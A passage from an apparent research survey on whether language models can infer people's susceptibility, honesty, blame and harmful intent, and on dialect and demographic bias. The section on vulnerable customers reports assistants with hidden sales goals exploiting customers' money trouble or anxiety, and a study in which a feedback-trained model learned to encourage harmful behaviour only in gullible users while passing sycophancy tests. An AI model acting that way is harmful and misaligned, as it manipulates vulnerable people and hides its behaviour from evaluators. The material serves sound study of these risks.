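The two groups may not differ in how easily they are influenced. Participants were sorted by the changes in their ratings, and nobody knows how each person's rating would have changed without GPT-5's arguments. Each participant also had only one conversation, so people whose views on social media held firm might have changed their minds on another subject. The sorting method would have produced two groups even if reactions had varied smoothly from person to person.

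Moore and colleagues also had language models play the person being persuaded. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated the human-likeness of an ordinary prompted model at about 65 out of 100, compared with 80 for the real people. A simulation that tracked beliefs as explicit probabilities scored 81. These scores measure how well a model imitates people, not how well it predicts them, but if a model gets wrong how people usually change their minds, there is reason to doubt that it can tell who will change theirs.

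### Tailored and wrongly tailored appeals

Researchers can more easily test whether acting on an inference changes behaviour, because they can assign messages at random. The best design compares a message that fits the reader with one that fits someone else and one written for everybody. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used this design in two experiments with 658 and 642 people in the United States.

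Participants first stated their age, gender, politics and religiosity. They then saw six social media posts asking for donations to six cancer charities, and could divide a bonus of ten cents between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three included one post written for the participant's own profile, one generic post and one written for a contrasting profile. For an older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, the contrasting profile would be a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

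In the first experiment, correctly personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. Wrongly personalised posts raised less than correctly personalised ones, but not significantly less than generic ones. In the second experiment, correct personalisation raised donations. The table shows average results from the second experiment, with reactions scored as 1 for a like, 0 for neutral and −1 for a dislike.

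| | Correctly personalised | Generic | Wrongly personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given, all posts | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Reaction to GPT-4.5's posts | .68 | .65 | .46 |
| Rated persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

Caffier and colleagues write in their discussion that wrongly personalised messages consistently did worse than generic ones. For GPT-4.5's posts, this was true of reactions and rated persuasiveness in both experiments. But the difference in donations was not significant in either, so people can evidently dislike a message that misjudges them and still give to the charity.

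How much harm a wrong guess does therefore depends on what the sender wants. Reactions to GPT-4.5's posts were .03 higher with a correct profile than with the generic version, which was not a significant difference, and .19 lower with a wrong one. If every mistake meant a contrasting profile, the model would have to guess right about 86% of the time (.19 / .22) just to match the generic posts. For donations, a wrong profile did almost no harm. Participants stated their own profiles, so the gains in the table assume error-free inference. A model that had to guess would probably gain less.

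The gain in donations was also small, at 2.6% of the ten-cent bonus, or about a quarter of a cent per post. Having GPT-4.5 write the post instead of a person raised donations by about as much, 2.8% of the bonus. Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalisation worked better in the second experiment because the human writers wrote for people like themselves, whereas in the first, behavioural science students wrote for many kinds of reader. But the second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, and the researchers found no significant difference between how much personalisation helped the human posts and how much it helped GPT-4.5's, so chance may explain the difference between the experiments.

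### Tailoring compared with a strong general message

Larger studies also suggest that most of the persuasive effect comes from a good general message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people talked with chatbots about political issues. Some of the chatbots received the person's demographic details or initial opinion, and the researchers also tried training models to personalise. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (2026), personalisation had a small effect compared with model size, post-training, and instructions to use particular rhetorical strategies.

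*Tailored to you* compares this with a more favourable result. In 2024, Matz and colleagues matched ChatGPT's messages to people's personality or political ideology. People found these messages more persuasive than unpersonalised ones, and the matching also affected how much they were willing to pay or donate.

Some of the disagreement may come from the kind of information used to tailor messages. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to demographics or opinions shouldn't help if people give those attributes little weight. For example, a 40-year-old woman may not think about her age or sex when she considers a sugar tax. On this view, tailoring to personality and moral values should work better. Accurate inference would then matter more, because people state their age far more often than their level of openness.

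The evidence for personality is mixed too. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) tested messages meant to help people change their behaviour, some written by a language model that had the recipient's personality scores. Recipients didn't rate those messages detectably better than the others. People who received a larger share of them gave better ratings overall, which might mean the benefit builds up over time. But this second result compares different people, so it is weaker evidence than the first, which compares ratings by the same person.

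Advertising research doesn't settle whether models can tell who is easily influenced. In Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues' *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people with matching personalities preferred a language model's personality-tailored adverts to human-written ones about half the time (51.1%). When the adverts used general principles such as authority and consensus, people preferred the AI versions 59.1% of the time. Both figures compare AI with human authors, so they don't show how much tailoring adds to a generic advert.

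A person's passing state might be more useful to a persuader than their traits. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual reality headsets argue with GPT-4 Turbo, which always took the opposite side. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone. Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those conversations and 26% of the others. Participants didn't learn about the sensing until halfway through the session.

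Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot read people correctly, so the result is only suggestive evidence that it can read people and exploit what it finds. In the comparison conversations, they removed both the data and the instructions to infer a state. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, and that change of style might have been more persuasive whatever the person was feeling. Giving the chatbot someone else's heart rate and pupil data would separate the effect of reading people correctly from the effect of style, as the wrongly personalised posts did for donations. The study had only 24 people, so the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

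### When customers disclose a vulnerability

People sometimes tell a model that they are anxious or short of money, so it doesn't need to infer this. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether company assistants use such statements against customers. It covers 15 models and 619,600 replies in 540 everyday situations, such as choosing between a $150 travel voucher and a $420 refund.

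The researchers first asked each model up to 20 times which of two options it recommended, and kept only the situations in which it clearly preferred one. They then gave the model instructions, which the customer couldn't see, that made the other option the company's goal. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence. For example, one version included "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and the other included "Money is not an issue for me right now". The other pairs contrasted anxiety with calm, ignorance of the subject with knowledge of it, and having nobody to talk to with having family and friends.

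A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the company's option, decide immediately or stop asking others. Sympathy alone didn't count. The measure of targeting compares two increases:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, vulnerable customers) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, other customers)

Suppose a goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 2% to 20% when a customer is short of money, and from 1% to 9% when the customer isn't. The increases are 18 and 8 percentage points, so targeting is the difference, 10 points. Subtracting the second increase removes the pushiness that the goal produces with every customer.

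Across the nine open models, an openly stated goal led to targeting of 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 for anxiety. Whether the customer had nobody to talk to made no detectable difference. Targeting was −3.4 points for ignorance, meaning the goal led the models to use a customer's knowledge as a sales argument more often than a customer's ignorance. When the instructions also offered the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer wants and fears, targeting rose to 15.8 points for money trouble and 11.6 for anxiety.

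Twelve of the 15 models targeted anxiety or money trouble, but the commercial models differed widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Google model in the test, had a targeting score of 21.6 points for money trouble and 19.4 for anxiety. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever pushed the company's option. A model can also follow a sales instruction without targeting customers who are short of money. GPT-5.4 mini pushed the company's option in 31% of replies, but its targeting score for money trouble was −6.7 points, and it told one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

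The customers were fictional, so these results show only what the assistants wrote. Each exchange was also only one message and one reply. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, so people do follow such advice. It is unknown whether anxious or poor customers follow it more than others, and the assistants' targeting of them doesn't prove that they are easier to persuade.

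The labels are somewhat uncertain, despite the number of replies. Two language models judged every reply, and their agreement was much higher on whether it pushed the company's option (.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it exploited the customer (.60). Two people who checked 300 replies also agreed less about exploitation. When the two people agreed, their label nearly always matched the one the models had agreed on.

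Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate exploitative replies from ordinary sales talk. The best classifier was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. Language models not trained for this task were right at most 62% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

An older experiment showed that a model can learn to single out receptive users without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In the therapy conversations, some users approved of replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else proper advice.

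Those users were easy to recognise because their background details implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on that specific cue. Training rewarded any link between a cue and a thumbs-up, so the model didn't need a theory of who is gullible. Real users give fainter and less consistent cues, though an assistant that remembers past conversations would have more of them. After training in which 2% of users were receptive, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

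## Judging lies, blame and harmful intent

Whether someone is lying, deserves blame or means harm depends largely on what that person believed and wanted. A questionnaire can't settle this, because people with something to hide have a reason to answer falsely. Researchers who study lying can ask people to say things they don't believe, so they know which statements are lies. Researchers who study blame and harmful intent mostly ask other people to read a text and judge its author or characters. They can then compare a model's judgments with human opinions, but not with anyone's known motive.

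### Lies and false statements

Someone who argues that the Earth is flat is lying if they know it is round, but honestly mistaken if they believe what they write. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) built three collections of texts around this distinction, two in German and one in English. Participants wrote short arguments for claims such as that camels store water in their humps, and reported what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief. In the two later collections, participants stated their beliefs both before and after writing, because arguing for a claim can change the writer's mind.

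People are poor at detecting lies. They judge about 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, according to a 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo (cited in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025). Professional training seems to help only a little. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* reports about 59% accuracy for trained forensic professionals. One reason people detect lies poorly is truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are.

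Language models can have the same bias. Velutharambath and colleagues asked four models, including Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, whether the writer of each text was being deceptive. They told the models that a writer could hold false beliefs, so intention mattered more than factual accuracy. On the belief-based collections, all four models still labelled most texts truthful.

Mistral's explanations suggest that it gave little weight to intention. It judged four arguments about camels, two for the claim that the humps hold fat and two for the claim that they hold water. One argument for each claim was deceptive. Mistral rated all four honest, and its explanations treated even the false claim about water as accurate.

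When the researchers told the smaller models to reason step by step, the bias reversed and the models labelled more texts deceptive. They caught more lies but also mislabelled honest texts more often. The best F1 scores on the belief-based collections were only .53 to .57, compared with about .50 for guessing. One step-by-step prompt reached .73, but mainly because the model labelled everything deceptive. The larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, tended to answer "truthful" with every type of prompt and were not notably more accurate.

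### Court testimony, reviews and video

Models appear much better at detecting lies in some other collections of statements. Miah and colleagues tested models on three, which differ in how researchers know who lied. The table shows the share of correct judgements. About half of the statements in each collection are deceptive.

| | Court testimony | Remarks about acquaintances | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
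| Material | 121 video clips | 320 videos | 1,600 texts |
| Evidence of lying | The outcome of the trial | Researchers told the speakers when to lie | Paid writers invented half of the reviews |
| GPT-4o, given the text and labelled examples | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Best language model fine-tuned on the text | 75.2% | 66.6% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2VL, given only the video and no training | 51.2% | 50.3% | no video |

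The 92.3% for hotel reviews may be weak evidence of an ability to detect lying. The honest reviews came from sites such as TripAdvisor, so a model could succeed by learning how paid writers differ from real guests. The fake reviews also apparently resembled one another, which fits this explanation. When Miah and colleagues retrieved the ten reviews most similar to a fake one, about seven were also fake on average, while in the other two collections only about half of the retrieved examples had the matching label.

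In the court clips, a guilty verdict was taken as proof of deception, so a wrongly convicted defendant's honest denial counts as a lie unless a later exoneration corrected the label. GPT-4o's labelled examples also came from the same collection, and some speakers appear in several clips, so it may sometimes have seen an example from the person it was judging. The remarks about acquaintances avoid most of these problems, because the same researchers collected the lies and the truths in the same way. GPT-4o did about as well on those remarks as people usually do.

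Video didn't help untrained models much, partly because they missed what it showed. LLaVA-NEXT-Video described a woman in one clip as making "minimal hand gestures", although human annotators had recorded complex hand movements. A conventional neural network trained on text, sound and video reached 83.5% on the court clips, so better use of video might improve the language models' results there. The same kind of network reached only 60.4% on the remarks about acquaintances. *DeceptionX* (2026) reports that its newer system for detecting lies in video was 56.4% accurate on those remarks after training on two other collections.

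The cues that models gave as reasons also varied in reliability. Llama 3.1 mentioned filler words such as "um" in 25 judgements of court testimony and was right in 84% of them. In the remarks about acquaintances, it was right in 61% of 28 such judgements. Vagueness was a less reliable cue. The model called 16 of those remarks deceptive because they were vague, but 11 were honest. People are often vague when they are telling the truth. One speaker said that friends had stopped spending time with someone because of "that whole reason", without explaining the reason.

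### Giving models a theory of lying

A good theory of deception might correct models that rely on the wrong cues. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested this with seven theories and four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements from five earlier studies. Every prompt summarised a theory's main principles, and half the prompts also included passages from the theory's most important publications. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them. Because both versions contained the summary, this comparison shows only that adding the passages didn't help.

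The choice of theory had a large effect on how often the models suspected a lie. The table shows the rates for three of the seven theories, averaged over all the models and both versions of the prompt.

| Theory | Statements called true | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | All judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach (honest people give details that others could check) | 32.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 55.2% |
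| Details and complications (honest accounts contain more of both) | 46.9% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 58.8% |
| Truth-default theory (most communication is honest, and people believe it by default) | 88.1% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 57.9% |

With every theory, the models were right less often than a program that called every statement true, which would have scored 59.4% because 416 of the 700 statements were true. Their overall accuracy was nearly as high with truth-default theory as with details and complications, but if half the statements had been lies, they would have scored about 51% with truth-default theory and 60% with details and complications. Details and complications may therefore have helped a little, while truth-default theory mostly led the models to believe people.

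The share of lies matters because overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

Suppose a judge is right about 85% of truths and 25% of lies. If half of the statements are lies, the judge scores 55% (0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 25%). If only a tenth are lies, the same judge scores 79% (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 25%). The judge is no better at telling lies from truths, and believing everyone would score 90%. The judge's accusations also become less trustworthy. Out of 1,000 statements with 100 lies, the judge would call 160 statements lies, and 135 of those would be true.

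People show a similar imbalance between truths and lies. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026) asked 246 people which cues they thought gave liars away, then had them rate true and false stories. Those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues found the true stories slightly more credible, but the accuracy of their beliefs was unrelated to their ratings of the false ones.

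### Whether models or texts set the limit

The arguments about camels and similar subjects seem unlikely to contain dependable signs of lying that current models overlook, so a better model probably wouldn't help. Velutharambath and colleagues measured the signs that theories of deception predict, such as fewer uses of "I" and fewer details of time and place, and none correlated significantly with deception. Classifiers trained on these signs did about as well as guessing, and so did fine-tuned language models. In some other collections of texts, some signs did correlate with lying, but only weakly, and the signs that did so differed between collections.

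Some evidence suggests that the models were the problem instead. The video models clearly missed visible behaviour, and fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones on the hotel reviews, so the reviews contained information that the prompted models didn't use. However, the fake reviews were similar to each other, which suggests that this information may have been about who wrote the reviews.

Removing the speaker's face and voice probably isn't the main problem either. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes verbal cues, such as how detailed a statement is, as more diagnostic than nonverbal ones, and a text-only test keeps the verbal cues.

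The type of text may matter more. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that deception was unusually hard to detect in their participants' arguments because people use the same techniques to argue for something whether or not they believe it. The participants also had little to lose. Lies told to avoid prison might be easier to detect, but the court clips are too few, and their labels too uncertain, to show this.

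When a model sees only a single statement with little at stake, the main limit is probably how little the text reveals, even for models stronger than the ones in these studies. A model could make more progress by comparing the statement with other evidence, such as a receipt or an earlier account. For example, it could check an alibi against a train ticket instead of relying on the speaker's tone. According to truth-default theory, evidence and confessions are the two best ways to detect lies, and Markowitz and Levine's test allowed neither.

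### Responsibility and blame

Judging blame also requires a view of what someone knew and meant, as well as a moral standard. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models with human judges on 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. Some questions used scenarios modelled on psychology experiments, and others retold stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

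In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader knows but chooses building A anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The strike injures the workers. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame separately as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". Responsibility is how far a person is accountable for what happened, while blame is how much moral criticism they deserve after considering any excuses. Someone who acts under a threat may be partly responsible and still deserve little blame.

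The researchers took five dimensions from attribution theory, which explains how people judge the causes of one another's behaviour. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the artillery exercise.

| Dimension | Question about the person | In the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Was the action deliberate? | The platoon leader deliberately chose building A |
| Voluntariness | Was the person free from orders, threats or pressure? | The soldier was following an order |
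| Foreknowledge | Did the person know what would happen, or should they have known? | The general did not know about the workers |
| Controllability | Could the person have prevented it? | The platoon leader could have chosen building B |
| Obligation | Did the person have a duty to prevent it? | The general may have had a duty to check the buildings |

Intention here refers to the action, not its result. The platoon leader meant to hit building A, but it is unclear from the scenario whether injuring the workers was the aim.

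Grok-4.3 came closest to the human judges. Averaged over judgements of responsibility and blame and four styles of prompt, it chose the same level as they did 58% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four levels at random. When a scenario involved several people, its ranking of them correlated with the human ranking at .63. Most models matched the human level more often for responsibility than for blame, but their rankings of people were closer to the human rankings for blame. They could often tell who deserved more blame, even when they disagreed with the human judges about how much. Larger open models agreed with the human judges more than smaller ones did.

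The 58% is low considering that Yu and colleagues kept only questions on which two psychology experts agreed. The experts had labelled every question independently and agreed on 86.8% of them. However, choosing "medium" where the experts chose "high" counts as just as wrong as choosing "no". The labels are also the moral opinions of two people, so a different answer isn't always a mistake.

The researchers trained probes on five open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, to test whether the five dimensions appear in the models' internal states. The probes predicted all five dimensions better than chance in most of the middle and later layers. For intention and obligation, their accuracy approached 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, where guessing would score 50%. In these three models, the probes also outperformed a classifier that saw only the scenario's word frequencies in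 most layers. In Garg's comparison, probes for users' age and gender failed a similar check, so this is better evidence that the models represent something beyond the wording.

Yu and colleagues then shifted the models' activations along each dimension. In all five models, strengthening intention or obligation 60% or 80% of the way through the layers tended to raise the responsibility and blame that the model assigned, and weakening them tended to lower both. Random shifts of the same size didn't have the same effect. Shifting controllability rarely had the predicted effect.

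These small models' judgements of blame therefore depend partly on whether they represent an action as deliberate, and are likely to be wrong if that representation is wrong. In the artillery scenario, the narrator states who knew about the workers, so it is easy to tell whether the harm was deliberate. In a real investigation, the general and the platoon leader might each deny knowing, and a model would first have to decide whom to believe.

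### Dangerous subjects and dangerous purposes

Chatbots have to judge intent before any harm has happened. Suppose two people ask, "How do I get past the lock on someone else's phone?" One wants the photos on her late father's phone, and the other wants to read his wife's messages. The subject is equally sensitive in both cases, but only the husband's purpose is harmful. A harmless subject can also serve a harmful purpose, as when a stalker asks what time a choir practice ends. A filter that blocks dangerous subjects would therefore stop the daughter's question but not the stalker's.

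In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust their answers to the purpose of a request. They built 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and added four rewordings of every ambiguous version. Average safety, the share of all answers that were safe, can hide inconsistency. For example, a model that gives 270 safe answers across 100 sets of three requests could be safe on all three versions in anywhere from 70 to 90 sets. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions more often. Changing only the wording of an ambiguous request could also turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

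A model that refused every request would be safe on all three versions without understanding the purpose of any, so the researchers also measured helpfulness, counting unsafe answers as zero. GPT-5.4 scored highest on this measure, at .56 out of 1. The results may favour two of the tested models, since GPT-5.4 wrote the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. The malicious versions also make their purpose clear, which real wrongdoers have good reason to avoid.

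### Classifiers that state the intent first

Many services use a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests as safe or harmful before the chatbot answers. Most classifiers go straight from the request to the label. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained classifiers to state what the user is trying to achieve before giving the label. If such a classifier makes a mistake, a reviewer can check whether it misidentified the user's purpose or identified it correctly and still chose the wrong label.

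For training data, the researchers selected difficult requests, to which an earlier set of classifiers had assigned a 35% to 65% probability of harm. Human annotators wrote a one-sentence description of the user's intent for each request and judged whether the request was harmful. They produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests.

The researchers used these annotations in several ways. In the simplest, they trained a model to copy the human description and label. Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 on five outside tests rose from .749 without this training to .792 with it. In another, they gave the model pairs of descriptions, one from a person and one that misread the request, and trained it to prefer the first. The best version reached .812, but the average over ten versions was .795, hardly better than the .792 from copying.

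The best results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours those with a high reward:

reward = format × label × length × intent

The reward is the product of scores for different aspects of the answer, so a wrong label makes the reward zero however good the description is. Another language model, Gemma-3-27B, compared each description of the intent with the human one.

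The average F1 was .836 with the full reward and .818 with a reward for only the format and the label, so rewarding an accurate description of intent added .018. F1 rose from .904 to .958 on a test with many harmless requests that sound dangerous, and from .685 to .743 on real conversations, but fell slightly on two of the other three tests. GPT-5.4 scored .815 without special training. The model trained without the intent reward also had to state an intent, so the .018 doesn't measure the benefit of stating one.

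In some of the remaining errors, the simpler classifier accurately described a harmless purpose but still labelled the request harmful, apparently because of a word that sounded dangerous. In others, it repeated the user's cover story as the intent and missed the harm. About 30% of its errors persisted across three more advanced versions. Many of these involved requests with a misleading cover story or with both good and bad uses.

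The annotators also had trouble with such requests. They agreed only moderately on harm (kappa 0.55), and their labels matched the original dataset's for only 72% of the requests. They saw only the request and never asked the user what it was for. The classifier therefore learned to reproduce what a careful reader would suspect, which is useful for screening but can differ from what the user wanted.

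### The intent behind disinformation

Published articles are much longer than most requests, so they might reveal more about their authors' aims. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) presents MALINT, a collection of 1,600 English news articles. Annotators working with professional fact-checkers classed 584 of them as disinformation, then marked which of five malicious aims, if any, each of those served.

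The table compares the best prompted language model with the best smaller model trained on the collection. The last column shows a classifier that only counts words. All figures are F1 scores for detecting one aim at a time.

| Aim | Prompted | Trained | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining public institutions | .702 | .696 | .581 |
| Changing political views | .496 | .486 | .376 |
| Undermining international organisations | .604 | .649 | .477 |
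| Promoting stereotypes or social divisions | .479 | .614 | .424 |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | .738 | .683 | .595 |

No model was best at everything, and even the best ones made many errors. A word-counting method scored fairly close to the prompted models on some aims, perhaps because articles that attack science or NATO tend to mention them. When the models had to identify all the aims of an article at once, the best trained model had a weighted F1 of .821 and the best prompted model had .570.

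The annotators found aims harder to judge than credibility. Two of them initially agreed on 85% of the credibility labels but only 65% of the aim labels, and reached their final labels through discussion. The aim labels describe what an article appears designed to do and can't show whether its author knew it was false. An article by someone who sincerely believes that vaccines are a plot could receive the same label as one by someone who invented the plot to sell pills. Velutharambath and colleagues' collections do distinguish such errors from lies.

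Analysing aims first nevertheless helped models recognise disinformation. Modzelewski and colleagues asked a model to look for each of the five aims and explain its answers. They then gave it this analysis, warned it that the text might hide malicious intent, and asked whether the text was disinformation. Across five models and five English datasets, the average F1 rose from .716 to .778, a relative gain of about 9%. It also rose from .789 to .849 on texts published after the models' training data ended, which the models could not have memorised. In six other languages, the average gain was about 20%.

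This is good evidence that the procedure helps find disinformation, but weaker evidence that models understand motives. Misreading an article's aim usually made a model's results worse, but some models did better when they misjudged whether an article aimed to undermine international organisations. The warning could also make a model more suspicious of everything, and you can't tell from F1 alone how many additional accurate articles it would flag.

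### The same words with different intents

The question about the locked phone leaves intent undetermined because both people could write exactly the same sentence. Bayes' rule shows how much a message should change a judgement:

odds of a harmless purpose after reading = odds before reading × (chance of these words from a harmless user / chance of these words from a harmful user)

Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who want to unlock someone else's phone have a harmless purpose, which makes the odds 19 to 1. If people with harmful purposes are equally likely to word the request the same way, the wording doesn't change those odds, and even a very capable model can't tell from it which people are more suspect. If the model helps all 100, it helps five people with bad intentions, and if it refuses them all, it turns away 95 people with good ones.

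An explanation adds some evidence, but it is easy to copy. Suppose that 60% of harmless users say the phone belonged to a relative who has died, and 40% of harmful users say the same. The explanation is then 1.5 times as common among harmless users, which raises the odds that a user is harmless to 28.5 to 1. About 3.4% of the people who give this explanation would still have a harmful purpose, compared with 5% of everyone who asks. If harmful users learned that the explanation worked and all began to use it, it would be more common among them than among harmless users, and so would become a reason for suspicion.

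Earlier messages can provide better evidence, for example if the man has complained that his wife changed her passcode. Holmov and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's refusals depend partly on the intent it has inferred, so models make some use of such evidence. But the man could start a new conversation and leave the complaint out.

A chatbot doesn't always have to decide which person it is talking to. Uppaal and colleagues found that answers to ambiguous requests were much less likely to be unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it. Answering the original request only in general terms was not reliably safe. For the locked phone, a chatbot could explain how to ask the manufacturer for access to a dead relative's account, which usually requires documents such as a death certificate. That answer would help the daughter but be of little use to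 the husband.

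## How bias in training data and records reaches these judgements

A model may judge two people differently even when they send it the same facts, because it also reacts to signs of each person's group. Suppose the sleepless writer had sent the evening message once in standard German and once in Bavarian dialect. If a model rated only the Bavarian version as the work of an uneducated person, the dialect must have caused the different rating.

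Bias in data can get into these judgements in four ways. The training text may link groups with traits. The people whose preferences guide later training may favour some ways of writing over others. The model may have seen too little text from some groups to understand them well. And clinicians, police officers and other observers may write biased records, which a model is then trained on or given to read.

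Changing one cue in a prompt can show that the cue affects the judgement, but not where the bias came from. To show that particular data caused it, researchers would have to change the data, for example by training two otherwise identical models, one with the suspect text and one without it.

### Links between dialects and traits

Much of the research on dialect follows a 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues on African American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the study found that models produced fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied the writer's race. The gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

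*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, with descriptions of two writers, one who wrote in standard German and one who wrote in one of seven dialects. Some prompts only named the dialect, while others showed the same Wikipedia passage in dialect and in standard German, drawn from a set of 350 such pairs.

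The researchers tested six traits that Germans commonly associate with dialect speakers, such as being uneducated, careless, rural or friendly. In one task, the models assigned adjectives to the two writers. In another, they made decisions, such as which writer should visit a job-fair stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring farmworkers. The score for decisions is

bias = share that fit the stereotype − share that go against it

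A score of 0 means no overall bias, and 0.5 means that 75 of 100 decisions fit the stereotype. When the prompt named the dialect, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 for education, so it chose the job requiring less education for the dialect writer more than 96% of the time. When the prompt showed only the passages, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91.

Naming a dialect usually had a larger effect than using it. In the decision task, the scores for naming and using a dialect differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming scored higher in 88% of those. Bui and colleagues point out that safety work has focused on racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect, which could explain why naming a dialect still triggers the stereotype when naming a race often doesn't. The test itself may also contribute, because a prompt that only names the dialect gives the model nothing else to base its choice on, whereas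 a passage has at least some content.

Both tasks also required the models to treat the two writers differently, so the scores probably overstate the bias a model would show when reading one person's text alone. Some of the associations may be partly accurate, since dialect speakers are more concentrated outside cities, but it is still an error to apply that pattern to an individual, who may live in the middle of Munich.

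Bad spelling alone doesn't explain the models' bias against dialect speakers. When the researchers scrambled letters and words in the standard German text, the bias was weaker than with real dialect on every trait except friendliness. Friendliness was also an exception in the adjective task. People tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but the models' significant associations more often linked them with unfriendliness. In the decision task, however, the models treated dialect speakers as friendlier.

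Larger models were more biased than smaller ones from the same family. In the decision task, the larger model was more biased in all 22 significant differences for dialect passages and in 17 of 18 for named dialects. Bui and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more about the world, including its stereotypes. That would be consistent with the bias coming from the training text, but the researchers didn't vary that text, and they write that the source of the bias still needs to be found.

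### Stereotypes about users

A chatbot may also guess a user's demographic group from what they eat or do for fun. Yan and colleagues found that such cues changed film recommendations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) examined the guesses themselves in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used templates to write the user's side of 14,000 conversations. Some began with the user stating an age, gender, race or income group. The user asked for advice in six rounds, on either neutral subjects or ones associated with a particular group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

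They trained probes only on introductions that stated the user's group or left it out. Chen and colleagues had trained theirs on conversations that a model wrote in character, which were already full of stereotypes. For Gemma 2, the new probes classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of the conversations about stereotypically Asian subjects and 7.4% of the neutral ones. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

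When users stated their gender and then talked about interests associated with another one, the probe for Llama still read the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

Users would seldom have noticed this. When users who had not stated their group asked about it directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect questions revealed more. For example, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian subjects, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and Llama included Korean street food and K-pop.

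The probe figures probably exaggerate how strongly real conversations affect a model, because few people mention six stereotypical interests in a row. Garg's concern that earlier probes may only detect wording also applies here. The changes in the model's answers are better evidence, but they were smaller. When a user's interests clashed with their stated gender, Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the gender stereotypically associated with those interests between 7.8 and 26.3 percentage points more often.

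### Explaining success and failure

Stereotypes can also affect the reasons a model gives for what happens to someone. A student may fail an exam because she didn't work or because the exam was unfair, and a teacher who believes the first explanation will treat her differently. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) used about 140,000 prompts to test how three models explain such events. Each prompt gave a person's name, and often their group, and described a success or failure. The model chose between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The researchers calculated

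d = (p(effort) + p(ability)) − (p(difficulty) + p(luck))

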